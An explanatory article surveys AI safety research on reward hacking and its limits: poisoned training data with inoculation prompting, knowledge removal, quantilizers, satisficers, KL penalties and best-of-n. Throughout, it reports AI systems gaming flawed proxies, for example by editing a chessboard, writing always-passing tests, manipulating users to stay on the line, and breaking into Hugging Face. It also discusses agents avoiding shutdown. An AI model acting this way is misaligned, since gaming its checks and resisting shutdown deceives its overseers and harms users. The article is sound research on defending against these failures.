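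The same effect appeared with misalignment. The poisoned examples showed a model reward hacking on small tasks, under a prompt that openly asked for it. Trainers use this safeguard, called inoculation prompting, so that the model will connect the bad behaviour with the request and won't produce it unasked. The clean examples were the model's own normal answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary prompt.

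Under the inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3% of the time before this training, 6.7% after training on 970 examples that were all poisoned, and 15.7% after training on 970 examples of which only a fifth were poisoned. Under an ordinary prompt the rate stayed at 4.5%, so a routine safety test would have found almost nothing. A prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but had not appeared in training produced a rate of 9.5%.

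In practice, a batch of training data could pass testing on its own but cause bad behaviour once mixed with other batches. Suppose the support company buys transcripts from several call centres, and agents at one of them subtly favour keeping customers on the line. The company fine-tunes a test model on that centre's transcripts, sees no change in its behaviour and approves them. It then trains the chatbot on transcripts from all the centres, and the chatbot learns to stall whenever a conversation follows the first centre's template. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such identifying features before mixing data, but they haven't tested whether this works. They poisoned their data deliberately, and their language-model experiments used two small open models. How often this happens in commercial training is unknown.

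### Why the risk is low for now

Leading models haven't caused a catastrophe despite this uneven training, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from misalignment in its own models is low. The report considers severe unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour very unlikely. For unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The hidden behaviour that Clarke and colleagues produced is context-dependent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity side of the document, notes that Anthropic had previously rated the risk from misalignment "very low".

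METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They did not think Anthropic's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

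METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The verdict still gives little support for crediting training with the present low risk, because METR relied mostly on the model being unable to do something terrible rather than unwilling to.

That reason gets weaker as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities models would need to speed up AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning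 threshold for automated research.

### Removing knowledge from a model

If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, developers could try to limit some capabilities on purpose. They usually do this by data filtering, which removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining. The resulting model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants to offer virology capabilities to a vetted laboratory and withhold them from everyone else has to train two models, which is very expensive for the largest ones.

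Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a cheaper method called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), developed with the research company AE Studio. "Dual-use" knowledge is what people can use for good or harm. GRAM adds neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each dual-use subject. On ordinary text, the model learns in the usual way. On a virology paper, it can use all its general knowledge to predict the next word, but only the virology module's weights change. Knowledge of virology therefore accumulates in that module, which the developer can delete after training or leave in place for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules.

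GRAM matched data filtering in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and deleting a module made a bigger difference in larger models. In a separate experiment covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, deleting a module did not harm general performance. An attacker who trained the model on a small amount of malicious data had about as much difficulty restoring the lost knowledge as after filtering, whereas knowledge that an "unlearning" method had suppressed after ordinary training came back easily.

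These tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they could help someone do damage. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

GRAM changes the network's layout but not the objective, the decision rule or the surrounding software. The support chatbot would send the same manipulative reply with its virology module deleted, because the scorer would still rank that reply first. Removing knowledge can prevent some reward hacks, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which required cybersecurity skills. It helps much less when the hack and the job need the same skill. For example, a coding agent must be able to read scripts to do its job, and the same skill lets it read the script that grades its work.

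### The case for a second line of defence

These failures give developers a reason to want protection that doesn't depend on training the model well. The cap of twenty messages would hold even if the chatbot had a habit of stalling that both the data screening and the safety tests had missed.

They do not show that architectural constraints work, which would take separate evidence about each design. Components outside the model also fail. The commentary on Anthropic's report mentions a gap in the company's classifiers for chemical and biological risks that went unnoticed for eleven months.

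Some constraints also depend on the training they are meant to back up. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, 15.7% of answers were misaligned. If a flawed proxy scored those answers highest, they would fill the top-scoring tenth, and a constraint that picks at random from that tenth would always produce a misaligned answer.

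## Choosing a good option instead of the best one

Several decision rules stop short of maximising, such as picking at random from the best-scoring tenth of options. Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent maximises its proxy, which an agent following these rules does not do. The rules can also limit the damage from an undiscovered mistake in the proxy, but how well they do so varies a lot, and the most obvious rule gives hardly any protection.

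### Why a threshold is not enough

The most obvious rule is to accept any option whose score reaches a set level, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. For example, someone satisfices by selling a house to the first buyer who offers more than a chosen price. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes satisficing as behaviour that aims at a range of acceptable outcomes and changes once it reaches that range.

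This is fairly safe for house sellers because the first acceptable offer is usually an ordinary one, but the rule doesn't require the choice to be ordinary. Suppose the support chatbot may send any reply that scores at least three more minutes of conversation. If the manipulative reply scores twenty minutes, it passes, and the rule doesn't favour the milder replies that also pass. A chatbot that checks the highest-scoring replies first would send the manipulative reply every time and still count as a satisficer. Raising the threshold makes this worse because it excludes ordinary replies first.

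SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximise, makes the same point about any goal of the form "at least this much", since the plan that maximises the total always meets it. A capable satisficer might also build a separate maximiser to reach its goal. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges this as an obvious objection to satisficing, because maximising can be an extremely effective way to reach a threshold.

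### The quantilizer and its bound

The paper that MIRI was announcing, by its researcher Jessica Taylor, proposed a more careful rule called a quantilizer. It needs a score for each action, a fraction q and a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source would take each action. The trusted source might be a group of human demonstrators. The quantilizer then works as follows:

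1. Rank the actions by score.
2. Go down the list from the top until the actions included have a combined base probability of q.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, the system imitates the trusted source. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that considers only actions the trusted source might take.

The safety guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The selected actions keep their relative probabilities but now have to add up to 1 instead of q, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. All the others drop to zero. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.) So for every action,

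Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, where c is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

The quantilizer does not use c, so the bound holds for every harm function, including those for harms the designer never thought of. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted source, and one with q = 0.01 causes at most a hundred times. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap on harm gets a higher expected score.

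The requirement that c is never negative is more restrictive than it looks. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens without it. Suppose that the true reward of the demonstrations falls short of the proxy by at most k on average, and that no action's true reward exceeds its proxy by more than c. Here c is a single number, the largest hidden benefit. Then

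expected true reward ≥ expected proxy reward − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q.

For example, rewards might lie between 0 and 1, with q = 0.1 and k = 0.02. If there are no hidden benefits, the true reward is at most 0.2 below the proxy. If hidden benefits can reach just 0.1, the possible shortfall rises to 1.1 and the guarantee is worthless. The guarantee fails because the hidden benefits of some of the demonstrators' actions may have been cancelling out the hidden harms of others, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

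Carey also proves that if hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation. Quantilization therefore suits tasks where an action can be much worse than it looks but not much better.

### The chatbot over one reply and over fifty

The support chatbot has 1,000 equally likely replies, and the manipulative one scores highest. The table shows the effect of different values of q. A reply at the 95th percentile scores higher than 95% of the replies.

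| Rule | Average percentile of the reply sent | Chance that one reply is manipulative | Chance of at least one manipulative reply in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 50th | 0.1% | 5% |
| q = 0.5 | 75th | 0.2% | 10% |
| q = 0.1 | 95th | 1% | 39% |
| q = 0.01 | 99.5th | 10% | 99% |
| Maximiser | Top reply | 100% | 100% |

For a single reply, q = 0.1 seems a good tradeoff because the chatbot still gets most of the available score, but the risk of manipulation grows with the number of replies. Over 50 independent choices like this one, the chance of at least one manipulative reply is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, compared with 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%, under the base distribution.

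The bound is weaker against harm that needs several steps. A scam might take three particular replies in a row, each with a base probability of one in a thousand. The chatbot would then produce the scam one time in a billion under the base distribution. If the scorer puts each step in the top tenth, the quantilizer produces it one time in a million, a thousand times as often. Each further step multiplies the factor by ten, so over a conversation of 50 replies the bound allows a factor of 10^50, which guarantees nothing. Taylor likewise found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

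The company could instead apply the rule to whole conversations, picking at random from the best-scoring tenth. The scam then becomes at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution. However, this doesn't help with harm that needs only one bad reply. About 5% of conversations under the base distribution contain the manipulative reply, and if they all score in the top tenth, the user's chance of getting one is about 49%. The company also gives up a lot of optimisation, because it now makes one mild selection instead of fifty.

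Ranking complete plans can also take far too much computation, because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent might face. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so computation need not rule the idea out. The base distribution's own harms still accumulate over a long run.

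### Tests of quantilization

An early paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), considers agents whose reward signal is sometimes corrupt, so that a few worthless states appear to have a high reward. One agent it studies picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. Suppose 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.8, and five of them are corrupt, with a true reward of zero. This agent's average true reward is then at least 0.76, whereas a maximiser that settles in a corrupt state gets nothing. The paper concludes that picking at random in this way may sacrifice a lot of observed reward but often gets more true reward.

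Carey ran the first tests with human demonstrations, in three simple simulated tasks that each had a flawed proxy:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finishing line on a hill as quickly as possible. The proxy rewarded being far to the right. The demonstrations were 901 runs that the experimenter played by hand.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to stay upright and travel forwards. The proxy rewarded leaning forwards at the ankle, which goes with better performance in human play. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
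- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and earns points. The demonstrations were 380 recorded human games.

The quantilizers were small neural networks that learned to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of the demonstrations. Carey compared them with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

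The maximisers gamed all three proxies, earning a high proxy reward and a low true reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned a higher true reward than the maximisers in every task.

The comparison with plain imitation was much less favourable. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Imitation is the safe option that a designer already has, so a quantilizer is only worth using if it improves on the demonstrations. It clearly did so in one of the three tasks.

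The results also didn't match the theory. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the reward could only be a penalty, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. Carey points out that the real quantilizers only approximated the ideal one, since they learned from a limited sample and imitated it imperfectly. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that gentle selection beats maximising a bad proxy, but weak evidence about the guarantee.

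Later work has mostly tested looser variants of the idea. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (2026) studies models that control robots by picking the highest-scoring of several candidate actions. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the chosen action's score is too high. The paper tries choosing randomly among several high-scoring actions, and cites earlier studies in which this reduced reward hacking in language models. This gives some support to randomising among high-scoring options, although a rule that still gives more weight to higher scores isn't a quantilizer.

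### Where the trusted distribution comes from

The bound only compares the quantilizer with its base distribution, so it is useless if the base distribution is bad. With q = 0.1, the bound rules out nothing once a tenth of the base distribution's actions are harmful, and Clarke and colleagues' poisoned model exceeded that fraction.

Human behaviour is the natural choice for familiar work. Thousands of support agents have answered billing questions, most of them decently, and a chatbot that drew on the best tenth of their replies would do well. The guarantee is weakest for tasks that people seldom manage, which is where a designer would most want superhuman performance. Suppose one human research plan in a million would lead to a cure for some disease. To find such plans reliably, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million, and it may then do a million times the expected harm of the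 people it learned from. If one plan in a billion would cause a disaster, the chance of disaster could rise to one in a thousand.

Sampling from a language model and keeping the best tenth is easy for short replies, but there is no established way to train a capable agent to act as a quantilizer over long plans. Forethought, a research organisation, called this an open problem in a reply to a reader.

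### Is a quantilizer a weak maximiser in disguise?

Choosing one reply in ten takes about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10). One objection is that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is therefore no better than a maximiser that can output only 3.3 bits, and that safety researchers had already found limiting an AI's output unsatisfactory.

The argument works in both directions. Suppose an n-bit computer program can describe a strategy. About one in 2^n random programs will produce that strategy, so it makes up about 2^−n of the base distribution. A quantilizer whose q is a little smaller than that will pick something at least as good. Conversely, a maximiser can number a long list of random strategies. One from the top 2^−n will usually appear within the first few times 2^n entries, so specifying it takes only slightly more than n bits.

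The objection correctly shows that the two agents reach similar scores, but they could still differ in the harm they do. It also assumes a base distribution of random programs. "Build a maximiser and run it" is a fairly short program, so it would be fairly common in that distribution, and a quantilizer would be dangerous. It is extremely rare among the things that human support agents do. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use random programs as the trusted source. It is also right about the limit on performance, because 3.3 bits of selection per decision won't turn mediocre demonstrations into brilliant ones.

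### The power-seeking result

Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most reward functions, an optimal agent in certain environments keeps its options open and avoids being shut down. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that stopping short of the maximum is not enough to remove this tendency.

In one example, Pac-Man can either die at once to a ghost or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. Assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings in every possible order gives six goals. An agent that maximises value survives under four of them, and so does an agent that minimises value, because two of the three endings require survival.

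A satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 always survives under the two goals that give death a value of 0. Under the other four goals, it has an even chance of surviving, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then at least n times as many reshuffled versions of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This holds for every decision rule that depends only on the expected value of the options, including satisficers and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. Staying switched on usually leaves far more outcomes within reach than being switched off. The result depends on someone being able to redirect the agent by changing its goal, which is also what makes an agent useful.

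The theorem applies to quantilizers only when the base distribution is uniform, because with a distribution drawn from people, the choice depends on more than expected value. Satisficers have no similar exception. The 1/q bound holds for either base distribution. If human engineers would disable their own off switch one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that imitates them has at most a one in 100,000 chance of doing so per decision, however useful that would be.

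The theorem also counts goals without weighting them by how likely a designer is to choose each one, and its notion of power is modest. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that theorems of this family fall well short of showing that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too. Similarly, an agent might find power useful but refuse to disempower anybody to get it.

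That is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict a takeover. It is less reassuring about a simple satisficer, whose single threshold takes no account of anything else. Thorstad also relies partly on GPT-4o's answer that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A chatbot's answers about what it would do are weak evidence of how an agent behaves, as o3's editing of the chessboard suggests.

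### Aiming for a target and choosing a safe way to reach it

Aspiration-based agents replace "at least this much" with a target or a range that has an upper end as well. In the simplest version, from SatisfIA, the goal is to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given value. The agent has a model of its environment and proceeds in four steps:

1. For each situation, it calculates the lowest and highest average totals it could still achieve.
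2. It picks two candidate actions, one that it expects to land at or below the target and one at or above it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with odds that make the average come out exactly on target.
4. Once it sees the result, it adjusts the target for the remaining steps and repeats.

Suppose the agent can buy one or two packs of three apples, and its target is five apples. It buys two packs with probability 2/3 and one pack with probability 1/3, so it gets five apples on average, though never exactly five. SatisfIA proves that this method always meets the target on average if the model is correct and the target is achievable.

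Meeting a target on average doesn't guarantee safety. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial global temperature could do so on average by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The support chatbot could average five minutes per conversation by manipulating a quarter of its users into staying for twenty minutes and hanging up immediately on the rest.

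Step 2 is supposed to provide the safety. Usually only one or a few plans maximise a quantity, while many hit a moderate target, so the designer can use explicit safety criteria to choose among them. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) suggests several. One is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. An agent that keeps this low avoids positions from which it could do a lot of damage. Another favours actions close to a default policy learned from people.

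Dima and colleagues also extend the method to several quantities at once. A shopping goal could be ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The quantities can also be probabilities, so the support company could ask for at least a 90% chance of solving the user's problem and at most a 1% chance that the user feels pressured. Such a goal limits a named harm directly, which a quantilizer can't do. But it only covers harms that someone has named and the agent's model can predict.

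Good safety criteria are hard to find. SatisfIA describes an agent that needs 14 apples within a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A criterion meant to discourage extreme targets made the agent harvest the maximum of six on each of the first two days. A similar one, meant to discourage extreme daily changes, made it do nothing for four days and then harvest six on each of the last two. When the project added the two criteria together, the agent still harvested six on the first day. These criteria account for only one step ahead, so the project prefers measures that also account for later steps, such as disordering potential.

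Any combination of criteria could also be another flawed proxy. Both SatisfIA and Dima and colleagues therefore advise against strictly minimising a safety score, and instead have the agent choose at random with a preference for safer actions. This shares some of the quantilizer's reasoning, since a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. Giving the agent a target also doesn't stop it from getting someone else to maximise on its behalf, a problem SatisfIA leaves unsolved.

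The evidence for these designs is almost entirely mathematical. The proofs concern whether the agent meets its target, and the numerical experiments in Dima and colleagues' paper measured how quickly the method finds the policies it needs. The experiments didn't test whether the resulting behaviour is safer. The method also needs a world model that is separate from a hard-coded decision rule. SatisfIA's assumptions exclude an agent made of one large neural network, so the approach doesn't carry over easily to today's language-model agents.

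### Risk aversion

A related proposal keeps the maximiser but changes what it values. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the last, so that a system with bad goals would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. This is fine-tuning rather than an architectural constraint.

One suggested utility function is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the system's wealth in dollars. It rises quickly towards 1 but never exceeds it, so owning the universe is worth hardly more to the system than owning $1,000. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the system assigns a 51% chance to people paying it as promised if it cooperates. An offer of $394 is enough to make it cooperate. With the same odds, a system that valued every dollar equally would cooperate only if offered about 98% of the universe.

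The deal fails if the system is more confident of winning than of getting paid. If it sees a 90% chance of success and an 80% chance of payment, no sum is large enough, because its utility has a ceiling. Forethought accepts this and aims the proposal at earlier, less powerful systems. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, since the system might choose a near-certain theft of $10 over working for a less certain $394.

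Developers would have to train on small gambles and hope that the caution carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. Before training, the model chose the safe option in astronomically large gambles 2.45% of the time. After training on low stakes, it did so between 46% and 67% of the time, depending on the method, so even the best method left about a third of the choices on the risky side.

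Leading models already have a little of this caution. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for certainty when the stakes are $10, and roughly 15% when they are $10 million. A system with the utility function above would give up nearly all of the expected value at $10 million.

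## Limiting how far a system departs from a trusted model

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single action can become. Developers of language models more often use a looser constraint, which limits how far the whole policy departs from a trusted one, usually the model before reinforcement learning. They measure this departure as a KL divergence and subtract it from the reward. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can make a rare action vastly more likely while its KL divergence stays small.

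### The penalty and its solution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the price of departing from it. The policy that maximises this gives each output x the probability

π(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the base policy with high-scoring outputs made more likely. Marklund and colleagues' rule for gentle optimisation has the same form, with λ = 1/β, so a smaller β means harder optimisation.

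The penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best policy would produce only the single highest-scoring text. In practice, models trained without it become repetitive and less fluent. Like MONA, the penalty works through the model's weights but counts as an architectural constraint, because it changes the net reward for each output.

### Best-of-n

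Developers can apply much the same limit without any training. In best-of-n, they draw n answers from an unchanged model and keep the one with the highest proxy score, as Chai Research did. They can keep an answer only if they draw it, so best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is under the unchanged model. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap. Wahi also gives an upper limit of ln n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence from the base model.

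For the support chatbot, with its 1,000 equally likely replies and a manipulative one on top, this works out as follows.

| n | Average percentile of the reply sent | Chance that it is manipulative | Departure from the base model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 0.1% | 0 nats |
| 10 | 91st | 1% | 1.4 nats |
| 100 | 99th | 9.5% | 3.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 99.9th | 63% | 5.9 nats |

If the replies' scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the KL-penalised policy with β = 1/n gives almost exactly the same chances of manipulation. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain that developers sample instead of computing that policy directly because calculating Z for a language model means adding up too many possible continuations of the text. They propose a variant called best-of-Poisson, which chooses n at random for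 each prompt. When scores are uniformly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalised policy with the same average score.

The two methods give very different results when one answer's score is far from the others. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that best-of-n depends only on how the scorer ranks the answers. If the manipulative reply scored 2 instead of 1, best-of-10 would still send it 1% of the time, whereas the penalised policy with β = 0.1 would go from sending it 1% of the time to more than 99%.

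### Rare outputs with enormous scores

This sensitivity to the size of a score can defeat the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and proves that whether the penalty works depends largely on how common enormous errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

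If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. To see why, suppose a policy raises the probability of some event from q to α and leaves everything else in proportion. It departs from the base policy by

KL = α × ln(α/q) + (1 − α) × ln((1 − α)/(1 − q)).

Raising an event's probability a millionfold, from one in a billion to one in a thousand, requires only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence. That is less than a hundredth of what best-of-10 sampling may use.

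How much the policy gains from this depends on the tail of the score distribution. If scores follow a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion output is about six standard deviations above average, so producing it one time in a thousand raises the average by only 0.006 standard deviations. If instead the chance of scoring above x is 1/x³, a one-in-a-billion output scores at least 1,000, and producing it equally often raises the average by about 1 or more. Rarer outputs can achieve this gain with even less divergence from the trusted model. An output with one chance in 10^15 scores at least 100,000, so producing it one time in 100,000 also adds about 1 or more, with a divergence of about 0.0002 nats.

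Such a policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time. Its true reward hardly improves, although its proxy reward can be arbitrarily high. The rare outputs that differ from the base model's do little harm if they are merely worthless, but if they are disastrous, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one is far too high.

The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. They also prove that if the errors and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true reward without limit.

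A bounded proxy, such as a score between 0 and 1, rules out the heavy-tailed case but can introduce a new flaw. If a trading agent's reward stops rising above a certain profit and stops falling below a certain loss, the agent has no incentive to increase profits or limit losses beyond those points.

### Errors in real scorers

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which are trained on judgments about which answers are better. One has 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous.

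They also searched for strings that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from the trusted model and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. This is decent evidence against the catastrophic case for these two scorers, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings and both models are small by current standards.

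But light tails aren't enough for safety. Gao and colleagues found that true reward eventually falls as optimisation continues, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because errors depend on quality. If a scorer's errors are normally distributed but much larger for mediocre replies than for excellent ones, the highest scores will go mostly to mediocre replies whose errors happened to be large and positive. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors are largest for bad answers, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random.

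They also work out what happens when the true reward is bounded and the errors are independent of it. If the errors are normal, best-of-n approaches the best available true reward as n grows. If the tail of the errors shrinks exponentially, the true reward levels off. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the true reward first rises and then falls back to the base model's average.

To see how often this happens, Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 answers per prompt from four models, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and code. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures among the top-scoring answers were rare, and all were in code generation. They then used half the data to decide where to cap n and the other half to check the cap. This procedure predicted where a cap would help about as well as the scorer's ordinary ranking accuracy did.

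A company that tests its chatbot at n = 32 and finds no problem has learned very little about how it will behave at n = 1,000. Best-of-n mostly picks answers whose scores are in the top 1/n, so at n = 64 about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1%. A flaw confined to the top 0.1%, like the chatbot's manipulative reply, has little effect until n is in the hundreds.

### Setting the strength of the penalty

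A penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking may also stop the model from learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training on coding tasks in which a model could define its own test function that always passed. Without a penalty, 49.8% of the model's responses under one prompt combined such a test with a wrong solution. Strengthening an ordinary KL penalty suppressed the hack but also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's.

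Other limits may offer a better tradeoff. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where the reward changes little as the weights change, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This method outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments, including one where the model could otherwise hack the judge that graded its mathematics answers.

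In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) compare the KL penalty with a stricter one based on chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The KL penalty reweights answers by the exponential of their scores, while the stricter one reweights them in proportion to their scores. Under the stricter penalty, the chatbot's manipulative reply would appear only 0.2% of the time, but good replies would gain just as little. Their method moves between the two rules for each prompt, depending on how the scores cluster near the top. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But the pattern of scores alone can't show which high scores are mistakes. Gui and colleagues' audit can identify them, but it needs answers already marked as right or wrong.

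### Staying close to an imitator

All these limits compare a policy with its base model, which only imitates the people whose behaviour it learned from. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the base model and still end up far from how those people behave.

KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose human support agents never send a certain threatening reply, but the imitator is uncertain about this and assigns the reply a probability of one in a million. The agents' divergence from the imitator is only about a millionth of a nat, so the imitator is still an almost perfect copy. A policy that sends the threat one time in a thousand diverges from the imitator by only about 0.006 nats, but its divergence from the agents is infinite because they never send that reply.

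This matters most in situations that the people never faced. A careful imitator has to give some probability to many things they might do there, especially simple behaviours. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that gives some weight to every computable pattern and more weight to those with shorter programs. "Act normally until a new kind of event happens, then maximise reward" takes only a slightly longer program than "act normally". The imitator therefore has to give it a non-negligible probability, and a policy can switch to it with a KL divergence that depends on the extra length of the program.

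The policy uses that much of its KL budget only once, however long it then runs. Collecting more human data barely helps, because simple new events keep occurring. The safe KL budget grows with the amount of data more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

Cohen and colleagues also tried this with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, which served as the base policy and also played a student. The trained agent played a teacher and earned reward when a small classifier rated the student's replies as positive. Its total budget for departing from the base policy was 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

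With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward. Because empty turns are short, the teacher could collect many of these rewards. It used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. The teacher with 10 nats did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of cases and to the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%.

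A budget of 10 nats is less strict than it sounds, because it lets a policy always do something that the base model does about one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, so the policy had probably moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. Making the conversation longer with the same total budget didn't make silence less frequent, so a low average departure per token gives little protection.

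The experiment shows a trained agent amplifying a simple, unhelpful pattern that its base model had failed to rule out. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, which is about behaviour that is simple because it maximises the reward, whereas silence is simple whether or not it does. The researchers also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because that agent had not learned to earn much reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

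Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which works as follows:

1. Keep a set of models of the demonstrators that are still plausible given what they have done so far.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask a human what to do.

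Suppose three plausible models of the support agents assign probabilities of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and zero to the threatening reply. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest, zero. If the models assign probabilities of 10%, 8% and 5% to an ordinary reply, the imitator uses 5%.

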